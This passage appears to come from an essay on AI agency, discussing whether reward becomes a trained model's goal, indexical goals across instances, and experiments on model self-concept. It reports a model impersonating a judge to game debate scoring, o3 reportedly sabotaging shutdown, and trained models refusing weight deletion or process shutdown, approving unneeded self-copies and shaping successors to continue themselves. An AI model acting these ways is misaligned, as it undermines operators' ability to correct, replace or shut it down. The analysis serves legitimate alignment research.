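All of these arguments become confused if they treat the reward as the trained system's goal. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal primarily or for its own sake. Reward has a mechanical effect on the system and is not a statement of how good an outcome is. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognize trash, move toward it and put it away. The robot may end up seeking trash without any interest in the reward.

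The policy-gradient formula fits this description, because the reward only multiplies the change to the weights. In WideSeek-R1, the program calculates the score after the episode ends, so no subagent sees its own score. A subagent trained on the team's reward could learn to care about accurate tables, to follow the lead's instructions closely, or to keep searching until two sources agree. All three would earn similar rewards in training but might lead to different behaviour later.

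Some critics reply that reward is still the target of the training process, which searches for policies that earn more of it. This is compatible with Turner's point, which concerns the trained policy. Others point to systems that plan. AlphaZero searches for the moves most likely to win, and its reward measures winning, so it makes sense to say that the running program aims at the rewarded outcome. The disagreement is sharpest over language models that exploit flaws in their scoring, which some critics take as proof that these models optimize reward.

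Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is only limited evidence that a model aims for a high score. In the debate experiments, one model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. It may have been aiming for a high score by any available means, or training may have reinforced a trick that worked. Telling the model in its prompt that the judge now penalizes such remarks could distinguish these explanations, because a model aiming for the score would stop making them, while one that had only learned the trick might continue. Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't have to become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule out that in some systems it does.

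A team reward doesn't prove that the team, or any member of it, wants what the reward measured. Even when instances have a goal, the wording of that goal affects how many agents there are. Arbel and colleagues distinguish ordinary goals from indexical ones, which an agent satisfies only by achieving them itself. For example, a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve that goal when a friend gets there.

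This distinction partly explains how one set of weights can play opposed roles. Suppose self-play gave the weights a single goal, "that I win". Two instances would then oppose each other, because "I" refers to a different player in each. If the goal were "that the table is accurate", all instances would pursue the same outcome. The weights could therefore produce rivals or allies without containing conflicting goals. But this assumes that each instance takes "I" to mean itself, and a language model might apply the word to something larger.

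### Training a model's idea of itself

Some evidence suggests that models already respond to whether copies of them will survive. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. But the warning also emphasizes that the model itself will end, which could increase resistance regardless of what the model considers itself to be.

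In October 2026, Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, reported an experiment that changed this idea directly. They trained models to identify with one of five things:

- Weights: the model is its exact parameters, wherever they run, and ends when no copy exists.
- Instance: the model is one running process with its context, and a second process with the same context is someone else.
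- Family: the model is its whole series, including earlier versions and successors.
- Goal: the model is its objective, and any system that pursues the same objective is also the model.
- Preferences: the model is its stable preferences, whatever has them.

The study used five models with public weights (Gemma-4-31B-it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Muse-Glimmer-30B), which gave 25 trained versions. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to and when it ends. Another model checked that the answers contained no preferences, intentions, value judgments or claims of consciousness. The training data therefore described what a model was without any statement that it should protect itself.

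The researchers then asked the models to make decisions in imaginary situations. In one, an operator wanted approval to replace the model's weights and delete every old copy. In another, the operator wanted to end the running process and start a new one with the same weights. The table shows averages over the five models, with the first two columns calculated from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

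| Trained to identify with | Refuses deletion of its weights | Refuses an end to its process | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical deployment takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated system takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 53% | 29% | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 71% | 11% | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Instance | 59% | 62% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
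| Family | 5% | 3% | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 23% | 9% | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Models that identified with their weights protected them more often than untrained models did, but were more willing to let their process end. Models that identified with their instance refused to let the process end about twice as often as untrained models. Answers to two shutdown questions differed in the same way. Both questions involved deleting the current deployment's weights, but in one an identical deployment still had a copy, while in the other an unrelated system took over. Models that identified with their weights usually accepted the first arrangement and usually rejected the second. Models that identified with their instance rejected both, since the instance would end either way.

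Training models to identify with their weights or their instance raised refusals by less than the paper's main text suggests. Hao and Ho report that, compared with the untrained models, refusals rose by 45 percentage points for models that identified with their weights and by 52 for those that identified with their instance. The appendix gives rises of only 18 and 32 points. The larger numbers are close to the gaps between each group and the models trained on the other four ideas. In the appendix, models that identified with a goal refused a new goal as often as they had before training (69%), and models that identified with their preferences refused changes to them slightly less often (91%, down from 97%). The untrained baseline is also uncertain, because gpt-oss-120b declined to answer most of these questions before training.

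Identifying with something that can exist in many places also affected decisions about copying. Untrained models approved an unnecessary copy of themselves 15% of the time, compared with 24% for models that identified with their instance and 53% for models that identified with their weights. Gemma was a large exception. Identifying with the weights reduced its approval from 69% to 9%, while in the other four models it raised the average from about 2% to 64%.

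In another test, each model decided how to train its successor. Models without identity training chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves only 4% of the time, and otherwise had it take instructions from the operator. The rate was 48% for models that identified with their family, 44% for their goal and 43% for their preferences. It stayed near 10% for models that identified with their weights or their instance, neither of which a newly trained successor would share. When the models could devote half of the successor's training data to one kind of identity, all five groups still chose their own kind between 67% and 88% of the time.

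Hao and Ho trained each version only once and tested it with multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations. A model may have inferred which answer fitted its new description of itself, and might act differently if it had real control over its weights. Even so, brief training on what "I" means changed which losses the models objected to, although no reward favoured one loss over another. Models with the same starting weights could learn to treat a copy as themselves or as a separate agent. Developers can change a model's account of what it is so easily that the account gives little evidence about which candidate is the agent.

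None of the five ideas defined a model as a team of instances working together. A sixth came closest, defining a model as its weights together with its tools, access and memory. Models with this idea of themselves identified an identical deployment as themselves in 85–100% of answers. Copies never shared a task in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a subagent that regarded its whole team as "I" would report its own failed search more honestly.
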